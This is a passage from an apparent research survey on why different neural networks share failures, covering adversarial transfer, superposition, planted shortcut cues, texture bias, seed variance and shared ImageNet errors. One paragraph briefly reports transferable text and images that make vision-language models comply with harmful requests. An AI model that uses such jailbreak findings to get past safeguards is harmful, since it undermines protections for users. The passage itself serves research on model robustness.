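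Li and colleagues followed the method of Ilyas and colleagues to make two sets of images, one in which only robust features predicted the label and one in which only non-robust features did. They extracted both kinds of feature from supervised networks. They trained a network with each objective on each set and fitted a linear classifier to its internal representations. They divided each accuracy by the accuracy the same objective achieved with ordinary images, to allow for differences in how well the objectives work in general.

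On Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes, non-robust features scored 0.645 with supervised learning but less than 0.15 with contrastive learning and with diffusion. Robust features scored at least 0.67 with all four objectives. On CIFAR-10, non-robust features scored 0.433 with contrastive learning and 0.307 with the worst of the four objectives, while robust features scored at least 0.79 with every objective. The contrastive result is the most informative because the contrastive and supervised networks had the same architecture. The masked-image model was a transformer and the diffusion model had a third design, so their scores could partly reflect architecture.

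Li and colleagues also took non-robust features from networks trained without labels and tested them with each objective. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10, where random guessing gives 10%.

| Source of the features | Supervised | Contrastive | Masked-image | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 18.7% | 60.0% | 10.1% | 13.7% |
| Masked-image | 12.0% | 21.7% | 22.2% | 15.5% |
| Diffusion | 14.1% | 14.1% | 18.1% | 31.1% |

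Features from each source were most useful with the objective they came from, though for masked-image features the margin over contrastive learning was tiny.

Attacks showed a similar separation. Classification accuracy was 78.5% without an attack, 70.3% under an attack designed to disrupt the contrastive objective, and 0.8% under an attack aimed directly at classification. The separation was only partial, since accuracy fell to 33.2% when Li and colleagues simplified the contrastive attack so that it just pushed an image's internal representation away from its original position. In their transfer tests, the objective mattered more than the architecture. Attacks transferred well between three convolutional architectures with the supervised objective, but poorly between supervised and contrastive networks with the same architecture.

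Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are not real features of the images but something like shortcuts specific to one objective. Their results do not require this conclusion. The visible content of their non-robust images was unrelated to the labels. A contrastive network is trained without labels, so it will probably learn the visible content rather than the faint patterns that predict the labels. Its low score shows that its objective does not reward learning those patterns, but they can still be in the data, and a supervised network that learns them does classify real photographs better than chance.

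The training objective is a third cause of shared failure, alongside data and architecture. Most tests of transfer between image classifiers compare supervised networks with each other. If an attack transfers in such a test, the shared weakness may exist only because both networks learned to predict labels, and changing the objective might remove it even if the images and architecture stayed the same.

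### Changes to the input and changes inside the network

The attacks described so far all change the image. An attacker with access to a network's internals can instead change the numbers that one layer passes to the next. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) argue in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* that such attacks usually do not transfer, because networks can give similar outputs for the same images while representing those images differently internally.

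Suppose two networks each use two internal numbers, one for how much an image looks like a cat and one for how much it looks like a dog. The first network stores the cat score in its first number, and the second network stores it in its second. If an attacker changes the pixels to make the image more catlike, the cat score rises in both networks. But if the attacker adds 1 to the first internal number in each network, the cat score rises in the first network and the dog score rises in the second.

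Gupta and colleagues give a general version of this argument. The first network represents an image $x$ as a list of $H$ numbers, $\phi(x)$, and calculates its output as $w\cdot\phi(x)$, where $w$ is a list of weights. The second network uses the representation $Q^{-1}\phi(x)$ and the weights $Q^{T}w$, where $Q$ is a change of coordinates, such as a rotation. The two changes cancel, so both networks give the same output for every image, altered or not. However, if an attacker adds the same $\delta$ to each network's internal representation, the first output changes by $w\cdot\delta$ and the second by $w\cdot(Q\delta)$.

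When $Q$ is a random rotation, the best attack on the first network is as likely to push the second network's output the wrong way as the right way. The average size of its effect, as a share of the effect on the first network, is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi H}}.$$

For a layer with 512 numbers, this is only 3.5%.

To test the idea on real classifiers, Gupta and colleagues trained ten ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 that differed only in their seeds, each with about 95% accuracy. They searched for a single change that would make a network classify 20 images of one class as another. When they changed the pixels, the attack worked about as well, or slightly less well, on other networks as on the networks it was designed for. When they changed the activations at one of four layers, the attack succeeded against those networks but rarely against the others. Making the changes larger or searching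 for one that fooled up to seven networks at once did not help. Attacks at the first layer sometimes transferred a little, perhaps because the networks' representations have not diverged much there.

The result for pixels would be more convincing with smaller changes. The tightest limit allowed each pixel to change by 0.25. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is a quarter of the range, enough to draw visible traces of the new class. Such an attack would transfer because the altered image looks partly like the new class.

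The result for internal changes shows how little a failure to transfer can reveal about causes. The ten networks had the same data, architecture and objective. They also shared an input space, since a given pixel represents the same thing in all of them, but the internal changes did not transfer because each seed produced a different internal coordinate system.

Networks that share starting weights often represent information along similar directions. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned one small Llama 3 model on three datasets and saved 13 versions during training. They attacked some of these with a *soft prompt*, a list of numbers that goes directly into the model in place of words. These attacks consistently transferred to other versions, whereas attacks on separately developed models almost never transferred. The average similarity between two versions' internal representations was above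 0.9, where 1 means the same direction, compared with less than 0.05 for separately developed models. Transfer of this kind of attack is therefore evidence of shared starting weights, but only weak evidence of similar training data.

The same reasoning may explain an odd result about vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. Two earlier studies could not find images that reliably made several of these models comply with harmful requests. Gupta and colleagues found text that did transfer, although its success rate ranged from 0% to 100% across the models they tested. Many vision-language models consist of a language model and a component that converts pictures into the language model's internal numbers. Because this component works differently in each model, Gupta and colleagues suggest that changing the picture is more like an internal attack than like changing the text.

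### More features than dimensions

A rotation changes every internal coordinate but preserves the angles between directions. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026) argues that these angles can explain why adversarial examples exist and why they transfer.

Networks often need to represent more features than a layer has numbers. They can do this by giving each feature its own direction, which is called *superposition*. But a layer with $m$ numbers can have at most $m$ directions that are all at right angles to each other. If it stores more than $m$ features, some of their directions overlap, and activating one feature partly activates or suppresses others, a side effect called *interference*.

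A small example, adapted from one by Stevinson and colleagues, illustrates the problem. Suppose an input consists of three numbers, which are the evidence for classes 1, 2 and 3, and the right answer is the class with the most evidence. The network has only two internal numbers, so it gives the classes three directions in a plane:

$$v_1=(1,\,0),\qquad v_2=(0,\,1),\qquad v_3=(0.71,\,-0.71).$$

The network multiplies each direction by the evidence for its class and adds the results to get a point $h$. The score for a class with direction $v$ is $h\cdot v$, which measures how far $h$ extends in that direction. If the evidence is $(0.8,\,1,\,0)$, then $h=(0.8,\,1)$. The scores are 0.8, 1 and −0.14, and the network correctly chooses class 2.

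Now an attacker raises the evidence for class 3 from 0 to 0.2. Class 2 still has the most evidence, so it is still the right answer. But $h$ moves to $(0.94,\,0.86)$ and the scores become 0.94, 0.86 and 0.06, so the small increase in evidence for class 3 makes the network predict class 1 instead of class 2.

In another network, $v_3$ might be $(-0.71,\,-0.71)$ instead. The same attack would move $h$ to $(0.66,\,0.86)$, and the network would still predict class 2. Both networks must represent three features in two dimensions, and both have weaknesses, but this attack transfers only if they arrange the features in a similar way. A network with three internal numbers could put all the directions at right angles, so that evidence for class 3 would not affect the other two scores.

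The training data influence which arrangement a network learns. Interference is most harmful between features that often occur together, so training tends to arrange those features to limit it. If all the features occur independently, many arrangements work equally well, and the seed determines which one the network learns. Stevinson and colleagues tested this by training networks with different seeds on three kinds of data, using a larger version of the task above.

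| How features occur in the data | Average rate of attack transfer |
|---|---|
| Independently | 5% |
| In pairs | 33% |
| In a cycle, where neighbours often occur together | 98% |

All three cases used the same architecture and objective, and attacks worked against the original networks in each. Attacks transferred when the correlations in the data allowed only one good arrangement, apart from rotations. Rotations do not matter here because, as in the argument by Gupta and colleagues, they do not alter the effect of any change to the input.

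The vulnerability depended on limited capacity. When the layer had as many internal numbers as there were classes, Stevinson and colleagues found no successful attack in 1,000 attempts. With two internal numbers, going from four classes to eight reduced accuracy under attack from 75.8% to 11.1%. With five, going from ten classes to twenty reduced it from 87.2% to 33.5%.

This failure has an architecture cause, since widening the layer removes it without any change to the data, yet it can transfer 98% of the time. The layer's width determines whether such attacks exist, and the correlations determine whether separately trained networks are vulnerable to the same ones. Other architectures with an equally narrow layer could well share the failure.

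The evidence from real images is weaker. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 with a narrow layer just before the output. They used the angles between classes in this layer to predict how an attack aimed at one class would affect the others. The correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions, but only 0.16 when it had ten. Networks trained from different seeds also developed similar patterns of interference, with correlations between 0.80 and 0.99 depending on the layer's width. Similar patterns should make attacks transfer, but these correlations are not transfer rates.

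The similarity also depended on more than the CIFAR-10 images. When Stevinson and colleagues started from a transformer already trained on more than 14 million other images, the network made almost no mistakes on CIFAR-10, and its arrangement of the classes varied randomly from seed to seed. They suggest that the earlier networks had similar arrangements because they all tended to confuse the same pairs of classes.

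Widening the layer did little to protect the image classifiers. Accuracy under attack was 11.5% with two dimensions and 13.8% with ten, even though accuracy on unaltered images rose from 57.6% to 89.1%. Stevinson and colleagues take this as evidence that vulnerability is not just a result of low capacity, because resistance to ordinary blur and noise did improve with width. But if crowding in this layer were the main weakness, giving every class its own dimension should have helped much more. The attacks may exploit crowding in earlier layers or something else. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is enough to cause vulnerability, and accept that other causes exist.

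Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, go further and suggest that superposition may be the primary cause of adversarial examples. They trained small networks to compress 100 features into 20 numbers and then reconstruct them. They kept this width fixed and varied how often each feature was present in the data, from always to one time in ten. When features were rarer, the networks stored more of them in the same space and generally became more vulnerable, although vulnerability dipped when the networks stored features in opposite pairs.

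Gorton and Lewis changed the vulnerability by varying only the data, and Stevinson and colleagues changed it by varying the width of the layer. In these small networks, the vulnerability therefore requires both many rarely active features and too few dimensions to keep them apart. Training matters too, since adversarial training reduced superposition in Gorton and Lewis's networks without changing their width.

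In a ResNet-18, a realistic network, Gorton and Lewis could vary robustness and measure superposition but not the reverse, because nobody has a way to set the amount of superposition directly. They compared ResNet-18 networks with different amounts of adversarial training, using a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that tries to break a network's internal activity down into separate features. The autoencoder reconstructed the activity of the more robust networks more accurately, which they interpret as a sign of less superposition. This fits their theory, but adversarial training also discourages a network from using non-robust features. A network with fewer features to store would need less superposition, so the lower superposition could be a side effect of robustness instead of its cause.

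## Planted shortcuts learned by different architectures

Cues in the training data are much easier to control than superposition. In the *planted-cue* method, an experimenter builds training data in which several cues, such as colour and shape, all predict the right answer. The experimenter then tests the trained network on images where the cues predict different answers, to see which cue it relied on. Repeating this with several architectures shows whether they learn the same *shortcut*, a rule that works on the training data but fails when conditions change.

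*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a small fully connected network trained on pictures that each contained either a star or a moon. Stars always appeared in the top right or bottom left, and moons in the other two corners. The network could therefore classify by shape, by location, or by counting white pixels, because the moons were smaller. All three rules would also work on new pictures with the same arrangement, so an ordinary test could not reveal which one the network had learned. When the shapes appeared in other places, its accuracy fell to the level of guessing, so it must have learned the locations. This failure depended on the architecture as well as the misleading data. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network could not have taken this shortcut, because it applies the same filters everywhere in the picture.

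Geirhos and colleagues say that the architecture, training data, loss function and optimisation together determine whether a network learns a shortcut. The most common loss function for classifiers does little to make a network keep learning once it has found one simple predictor. Large learning rates, which make the optimiser take bigger steps, also favour simple patterns. Two architectures in the same experiment often have the same data and loss function and a similar optimiser.

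Researchers still use planted shortcuts. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) plants cues of several strengths in images. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) trains robots on data that pair each instruction with an irrelevant visual cue, then swaps the cues during testing. Its "shortcut rate" is the share of trials in which the robot attempts the task that the cue suggests.

### A shared order of preference among equally useful cues

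*Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (Scimeca, Oh and colleagues, 2021) used training data in which every cue predicted the label perfectly. For example, class 1 might contain only small red ellipses, class 2 only medium green squares, and class 3 only large blue triangles. A network could then classify every training image correctly by size, color or shape alone. This design was meant to rule out the explanation that networks share a shortcut because it predicts the label better than any other cue.

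The test images included every combination of the cues. A small blue square belongs to class 1 by size, class 2 by shape and class 3 by colour, so the network's answer shows which cue it followed. If there are $K$ cues with $L$ categories each, the score for cue $k$ is the share of all combinations on which the network $f$ gives the answer that this cue indicates:

$$\mathrm{acc}_k=\frac{1}{L^K}\sum_{i_1,\dots,i_K}P\left[f(X_{i_1,\dots,i_K})=i_k\right].$$

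Here $X_{i_1,\dots,i_K}$ is an image whose first cue has category $i_1$, second cue has category $i_2$, and so on. A network that relies only on colour scores 100% for colour and $1/L$ for every other cue.

Scimeca and colleagues used two image collections. The first was DSprites, simple shapes on a black background, to which they added colours. Its cues were colour, shape, size and orientation, with three categories each, and training covered only 3 of the 81 combinations. The second was UTKFace, photographs of faces, with two categories each for age, gender and ethnicity. They trained a fully connected network, a convolutional network (ResNet20) and a vision transformer, with ten sets of starting weights.

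On the simple shapes, all three architectures relied mainly on colour. The fully connected network and the transformer scored nearly 100% for colour and about 33% for each of the other cues, as expected if they used only colour. ResNet20 relied less heavily on colour and made some use of size, shape and orientation, in that order. No cue dominated on the faces, but all three architectures relied most on ethnicity, then gender, then age. These three cues did not fully account for the networks' accuracy on faces like those in training, so the networks probably also used an unlabelled cue.

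Blaming the data for the colour shortcut because it appeared in three architectures would be only partly right. When colour no longer predicted the label, the networks relied mainly on size. On the faces, they switched to gender when ethnicity stopped being useful. In both cases, changing the data removed one shortcut, and the networks used the next one in the order.

Every cue was equally useful in the data, so the data alone cannot explain why all three architectures relied on colour, or why size came next. Part of the cause must be an inductive bias that the architectures share. Testing a fourth architecture with the same bias would not reveal it, because that network would rely on colour too.

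Scimeca and colleagues say that the common factor depends on the cues, not the architectures. They argue that networks favour cues that are simple to compute. To estimate each cue's complexity, they looked for the smallest version of ResNet20 that could learn to label the training images by that cue with less than 1% error. Colour required about 1,200 parameters, size 4,600 and shape 17,600. Orientation required more than 273,000, the size of the largest network they tried. This matches the order in which ResNet20 used the cues. However, the estimate comes from a convolutional network, so it doesn't show that colour is simple for every learner. Colour is simple for a network that receives pixel values because a single pixel of the object is enough to identify its colour. A network that received only outlines could not use colour at all.

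There is also a theoretical reason to expect a bias towards simple cues. If one sets a network's weights at random, the probability of getting a particular function $f$ is at most roughly

$$2^{-aK(f)+b},$$

where $K(f)$ is the complexity of the function and $a$ and $b$ are constants. Simple functions therefore take up far more of the space of possible weights, and training is more likely to end at one of them. Scimeca and colleagues found some support for this in ResNet20. They started from weights that used orientation, shifted them at random and resumed training on the original data, and the network drifted towards colour. Weights that used colour stayed with colour even after large shifts.

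The shared order is unlikely to come from one particular optimiser, because Scimeca and colleagues trained the transformer with a different optimiser from the other two networks. But both optimisers follow the gradient of the loss, so the experiment does not rule out a bias from gradient-based training in general.

### What the architectures have in common

*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) reports a similar pattern in fully connected networks, convolutional networks and recurrent networks, which read their input step by step. All the features in its data were equally predictive. Randomising the simplest feature reduced the networks to guessing, but randomising all the others did not affect their performance.

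In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) looked for the part of a network that causes this. They distinguished a feature's *predictivity*, how reliably it indicates the label, from its *availability*, how easily a network can extract it from the input. They varied both properties in artificial data with two features and compared each network with the statistically best classifier. This comparison is necessary because even an ideal classifier should make some use of an informative cue.

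Linear models had almost no bias towards the more available feature. Adding a single hidden layer of nonlinear units created a bias, and deeper networks had a larger one. When the difference in availability was big enough, networks relied more on the available feature even though it was less predictive. A ResNet-18 classifying pictures by the colours of a circle and a square also relied too heavily on the larger object, even when the smaller one predicted the label better.

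Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues also derived an approximate rule for very wide networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Let $a_i$ be the strength with which feature $i$ appears in the input, and let $\mu_i$ be a number that increases with its predictivity. The network then relies more on feature 1 than on feature 2 if

$$a_1\mu_1>a_2\mu_2.$$

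A feature that indicates the right label 90% of the time has $\mu=1.28$, and one that does so 85% of the time has $\mu=1.04$. By this rule, the network relies more on the less reliable feature once that feature is about 1.24 times as strong as the other. Feature strength does not have this effect in a linear network.

So a shortcut can appear in every ordinary neural network and still be caused by the architecture. If the cause is nonlinearity, replacing a convolutional network with a transformer won't remove it, because both are nonlinear. A comparison with a linear model would reveal the cause, but removing the nonlinearity is rarely a practical fix because linear models are too limited for most tasks.

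Changing the kind of nonlinearity may be more practical. *Neural Redshift* (2024) measured the complexity of the functions computed by networks with random weights. ReLU networks tended towards simple functions whatever the size of the weights, whereas networks with other common units lost this tendency as the weights grew. Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, then used training to find new nonlinear units for particular tasks. In cases of shortcut learning, these units did better than ReLU by favouring more complex functions. On ordinary image tasks, the best units were almost identical to standard ones, which may be why developers have had little reason to switch.

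Availability also depends on the data. In *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026), the measured availability of a shortcut increased when the shortcut correlated more strongly with the label. The data can therefore make a cue both more useful and easier to learn, and a correlation that is common in training may be mistaken for a bias of the network.

### Cues that divide the architectures

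Other planted cues do separate the architectures. In *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers*, Suhail and Sethi (2025) added a white patch of 4 by 4 pixels to every training image, in a different place for each class. They trained fully connected networks, convolutional networks and vision transformers on four collections of small images, including handwritten digits and photographs. They measured how much accuracy fell when the test images had no patch.

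All three architectures were almost perfect with the patch and much worse without it, so the failure transferred. The drop was largest for the transformers and smallest for the convolutional networks on all four collections. This suggests that the architecture affects how much damage the shortcut does, even if none of them avoids it completely.

But the patch may give convolutional networks an unfair advantage. Only its location indicated the class, and convolutions make location harder to use, as in the example of the stars and moons, whereas a transformer receives the position of each part of the image. Transformers also tend to need more data than convolutional networks to learn to recognise objects, so some of their larger drop could come from recognising the objects less well.

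An experiment on handwritten digits gave the opposite ranking when the cue was texture. In *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) drew each digit's strokes with a texture and varied how often the texture matched the digit's label. They then tested a tiny convolutional network and a tiny network that uses attention, the mechanism in transformers, on digits with misleading textures. When the early training textures had matched the label only 25% of the time, the convolutional network got 63.3% of these digits right and the attention network got 95.4%. When the early textures had always matched, the networks got 3.2% and 48.0% right, respectively. Neither architecture is more prone to shortcuts for every cue, and a ranking from one planted cue may not hold for another.

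In Suhail and Sethi's experiments, a large learning rate made all three architectures rely more on the patch, while a small one encouraged them to learn the objects. Longer training on images with the patch also increased reliance on it. Researchers who train every architecture with the same large learning rate could therefore find a shared failure that changing the optimiser settings would reduce, without any change to the images or architectures.

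The architectures can also differ in their earlier training. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* trains its convolutional network from random weights but uses a transformer already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs.

### The order of the training data

Park and colleagues focused mainly on when a network sees a misleading cue, and propose that it relies on a shortcut if the cue predicts the label too reliably early in training. In their first experiment, networks had to recognise four shapes, each of which usually appeared with its own texture. The table gives the results on images where shape and texture indicated different classes. Guessing would be right 25% of the time.

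| Network | Training | Correct shape | Answer matches texture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | Ordinary | 5.6% | 87.9% |
| Small convolutional network | Random textures first | 81.2% | 10.2% |
| Small vision transformer | Ordinary | 3.8% | 93.7% |
| Small vision transformer | Structural images first | 64.3% | 12.8% |

After ordinary training, both architectures relied on texture almost completely. Training the convolutional network first on images with random textures raised its accuracy from 5.6% to 81.2% and hardly changed its accuracy on images with matching textures (89.4% and 87.7%). Training the transformer first on images that emphasised structure instead of texture raised its accuracy to 64.3%. Because the two networks began with different images, the gap between 81.2% and 64.3% is weak evidence about their architectures.

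This is strong evidence that the training data can cause the failure, since the architecture stayed the same. It is weaker evidence about the effect of order, because the early images with random textures also changed the content of the data by adding many examples in which texture was a poor guide. A cleaner test would use the same images and vary only whether the random textures came first, came last or were mixed in throughout.

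A later experiment gives more reason to think that order matters. Park and colleagues laid textures over the small photographs in CIFAR-10 and trained two convolutional networks from scratch. When the early textures matched the label no more often than chance, the networks correctly classified 30.5% of images whose texture conflicted with the label, compared with 8.8% when the early textures matched 75% of the time. But after a single pass through images whose textures strongly predicted the label, accuracy fell from 30.5% to 4.7%, and after 48 passes it was zero. The networks had seen many counterexamples to the texture rule, but these came too early to have a lasting effect.

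Searching a finished dataset for the source of a failure may miss a cause that depends on the order of the training examples. Texture and label could be only weakly correlated across the whole dataset but very strongly correlated in the last part of training. If two models learned from the same examples in a different order, only one of them might have the shortcut. Under the definitions used here, order is part of the training procedure, so it would be another shared cause in models that used the same schedule.

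When Park and colleagues degraded the images but left the textures predictive, networks still relied on texture. A filter for image quality would not fix this kind of fault, because the problem is that texture predicts the label.

### Where a preference for texture comes from

Networks trained on ordinary photographs often rely on texture too, even though nobody planted it as a shortcut. In 2019, researchers reported that convolutional networks trained on ImageNet tended to classify a picture of a knife with the texture of elephant skin as an elephant, whereas people called it a knife. Many people attributed this tendency to the convolutional architecture.

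Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, tested that interpretation. They replaced the convolutions in a ResNet-50 with attention and trained both versions with the same settings. They then showed each network pictures whose shape and texture conflicted, and measured its *shape bias*, the percentage classified by shape out of those classified by either shape or texture. The shape bias was 23.2% with convolutions and 20.2% with attention, so convolution is probably not the main cause.

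Changes to the training images had a much larger effect. Developers usually train on random crops, which can contain as little as 8% of a photograph. A small crop of a dog may include plenty of fur but not the dog's outline. The table gives the shape bias of a ResNet-50 as Hermann, Chen and Kornblith added changes one by one.

| Training | Shape bias |
|---|---|
| Standard | 19.5% |
| With colour distortion, blur and noise | 36.1% |
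| And crops of at least 64% of the image | 48.7% |
| And more frequent distortion | 55.2% |
| And three times as much training | 62.2% |

The final network classified most of the conflicting pictures by shape, although its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs fell from 76.6% to 71.1%. The training objective seemed to matter less, since a network trained with a contrastive objective had a shape bias of 37.0% and a supervised network trained with the same distortions had a shape bias of 40.4%.

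Texture bias had transferred between many architectures, and a common way of preparing the images explains much of it. Using central crops instead of random ones raised the shape bias of all four architectures that Hermann, Chen and Kornblith tried. Architecture also mattered. With random crops, AlexNet had a shape bias of 28.2% and VGG16 only 11.2%, and this difference was larger than the effect of changing the crops on either model. Both are convolutional networks, so comparing convolution with attention would not reveal the cause of the difference.

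Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) question this measurement in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. They point out that the pictures with conflicting shape and texture spread the texture over the background as well as the object, which makes texture the stronger signal. The textures also contain pieces of outlines. The people in the original experiment answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have encouraged them to think about shape.

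Burgert and colleagues removed one kind of information at a time and measured how much of its accuracy each network kept. An ordinary ResNet50 kept 80% when they smoothed away texture, but only 28% when they cut the image into a grid of 36 pieces and shuffled them, which destroys local shapes. The same architecture with a modern training recipe kept 62% after shuffling, about the same as a vision transformer (64%). People kept 76%. The training recipe evidently accounts for much of the apparent difference between convolutional networks and transformers. But the modern recipe includes distortions that may resemble the shuffling, so some of the gain could come from training on similar images.

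Other networks did badly after shuffling despite modern training. EfficientNet kept 24% and MobileNetV3 kept 22%, which Burgert and colleagues think may reflect their architecture or limited capacity. There is also good evidence that the data influence which cue a network uses. With the ResNet50 architecture and standard training, networks for everyday photographs relied most on shape, those for medical images relied more on colour, and those for satellite and aerial images relied more on texture.

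*On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) avoids comparing convolutional networks with transformers because its transformers were trained on more heavily altered images.

### One architecture and dataset with a hundred seeds

A difference between two architectures can also be an accident of a single training run. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned the language model BERT 100 times on the same sentence pairs to decide whether the first sentence implies the second. All the runs used the same architecture and pretrained weights, and differed only in the order of the examples and the starting weights of the final classifier.

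On ordinary test pairs, the 100 models all scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. McCoy and colleagues then tested them on pairs designed to expose the shortcut of assuming that a sentence implies any other sentence made from the same words. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor". Accuracy on pairs like this ranged from 0% to 66.2%, with a mean of 19% and a standard deviation of 17 percentage points. Guessing would give 50%. Random seeds alone could easily explain a 20-point gap between two architectures trained once each.

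Results for the same shortcut varied much less between training runs on passive sentences. "The senators were helped by the managers" does not imply "The senators helped the managers", but no model got more than 4% of such pairs right. A single training run would have shown this failure accurately but misrepresented the failure with doctors and lawyers. Every model started from the same pretrained BERT, so the stable failure could come from those weights, from the sentence pairs or from the architecture. McCoy and colleagues expect that the results would vary even more if the pretraining were also repeated.

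All 100 models were also wrong on 526 of the 9,815 ordinary test pairs, about a third of the errors that a typical model made. A few of these pairs seem to be mislabeled. Others require world knowledge, such as the length of a forearm, and some look like more cases of the shared-word shortcut. The failures that all the models shared had several causes, even though the data and architecture were fixed.

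McCoy and colleagues suggest that many solutions fit the training pairs equally well, so small accidents decide which one a model reaches. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes later work that supports this, in which models that relied on shared words and models that used grammar fell into two separate groups of solutions rather than a continuous range. McCoy and colleagues propose both a stronger inductive bias and training data with more varied sentences, either of which might make the better solution more common.

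The number of runs needed for a fair comparison may depend on the network. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each to recognise paraphrases. The standard deviation of the error rate was 0.80 points for the smaller model and 2.24 for the larger. Much of the smaller model's variation came from the limited size of the test set. Without that source of variation, the estimated standard deviations were 0.21 and 2.08 points, so a single run of the larger model is a much less reliable guide to its other runs.

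## Image classifiers that make the same mistakes

Two released image classifiers usually differ in architecture, training recipe and random seed at once. In *Trivial or impossible*, Meding, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues (2021) separated these differences by training networks on ImageNet and changing one factor at a time: the architecture, the optimiser, the seed, the order of the images or the sample of images. They then compared the networks' errors on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, which none of the networks had trained on. Kappa was around 0.7 whichever factor they changed.

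Changing the architecture therefore made little more difference than changing the seed, which is evidence that most of the shared errors do not come from one particular architecture. It is not yet evidence that they come from the data, because changing the training images made little difference either. Two networks trained on separate halves of ImageNet again had a kappa of around 0.7. But a fault found throughout ImageNet would affect both networks, as with the two halves of MNIST.

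### Trivial and impossible images

Meding and colleagues explain the steady kappa by looking at the test images. Thirteen of their networks all classified the same 48.2% of the images correctly and the same 14.3% incorrectly. If each network had misclassified a third of the images independently of the others, all thirteen would have been right on about 0.5% of the images and all wrong on fewer than one in a million.

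Eleven much more varied models, including vision transformers and models trained without labels, gave a similar result. Meding and colleagues call an image "trivial" if all the models get it right and "impossible" if all get it wrong, allowing one exception in each case. They found that 46.0% of the images were trivial and 11.5% were impossible.

A kappa of about 0.7 follows almost directly from such counts. If $k$ out of $n$ models get an image wrong, the share of pairs that disagree on it is

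$$\frac{k(n-k)}{n(n-1)/2}.$$

The thirteen networks were unanimous on 62.5% of images, so no pair disagreed on those. Suppose the other images were spread evenly, with as many missed by one network as by two, three and so on up to twelve. On average, 38.9% of pairs would disagree on each of these images, or 14.6% over the whole test. The average error rate would be about 33%, and independent networks with that error rate would disagree on 44.3% of images. Kappa would then be $1-0.146/0.443$, or 0.67.

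Almost any two competent networks will therefore score near 0.7 on a test with this mixture of easy and hard images. Like any difficulty function, the mixture does not explain why the hard images are hard.

Wrong labels are one possible reason that some images are impossible, but Meding and colleagues found that they explain only a small part of these cases. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021) cites an estimate that about 6% of ImageNet's validation labels are wrong. Even if all the mislabeled images were impossible, they would make up only about half of the impossible images.

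Some images have more than one correct label, so a prediction counted as wrong may be right. ImageNet has separate classes for "African elephant", "Indian elephant" and "tusker", which is defined as any animal with tusks. *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (2024) therefore counts "tusker" as correct for a photograph labeled "African elephant". The paper also notes that more accurate models may learn which of two equivalent labels the annotators preferred, so a better score on these images may reflect the annotators' habits more than an ability to recognise elephants.

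People can often tell which images are hard for networks. In experiments by Meding and colleagues, participants distinguished trivial from impossible images with 81.4% accuracy. Much of the difficulty must therefore be visible in the image, for example because the object is small or partly hidden.

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, found that different convolutional networks made the same mistakes more consistently than different people did, which suggests that the pictures alone are not responsible. Some of this gap could come from people's lapses of attention, which make their errors less regular. *Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors* (2023) gives another reason to think that some images are hard mainly for machines. Images that were hard for people also tended to be hard for machines, but an image's difficulty for machines was a much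 poorer guide to human performance. Machines' judgments remained similar to each other after retraining with different label sets or pretrained backbones.

The networks probably share something that people lack, besides seeing the same pictures. It could be ImageNet itself, the training objective, or a bias common to neural networks. None of these varied in the comparison between the two halves of ImageNet.

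### What happens when the unanimous images are removed

Meding and colleagues also removed the trivial and impossible images and measured agreement on the rest. For many pairs of models, kappa then fell towards zero. They conclude that the trivial and impossible images had hidden real differences between the models.

The obvious objection is that removing images on which the models agree must lower their agreement. With just two models, only the images on which they disagree would remain, however similar the models were overall.

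With eleven or thirteen models, removing the images does not force any particular pair to disagree. Two models can still make identical errors on every remaining image, as long as other models disagree with them. Meding and colleagues reply that the removal matters because it reveals pronounced differences between models, and this is fair for individual pairs.

It does not prevent the fall in average agreement, because the number of models that missed each image determines the average share of pairs that disagree, by the formula above. For the thirteen networks, if the remaining images are spread evenly from one error to twelve and the networks have similar error rates on them, the average kappa drops from 0.67 to about 0.22. For eleven models with one dissenter allowed, the remaining images have between two and nine errors, and an even spread gives an average of about 0.09. Even if every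 remaining image had either two errors or nine, the average could not exceed about 0.35.

We should therefore expect this procedure to give an average kappa close to zero, even if the models were all drawn from the same population. The useful information is in the variation between pairs. If one pair still had a kappa of 0.5 while the average was 0.1, those two models would probably share something that the rest of the pool lacks. Here too, a fairer test would use models that weren't used to choose the images.

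### Larger changes to the data or the architecture

The networks trained on separate halves of ImageNet saw different images of nearly the same kind. Other comparisons have changed much more. In *No One Representation to Rule Them All*, Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk (2021) compared a ResNet-50 with models that differed from it in various ways, mostly models with accuracy between 74% and 78%. They found that exactly one model of a pair was right more often as they moved from a new seed to new settings, then a new architecture, then a new training objective, and finally a new and much larger dataset.

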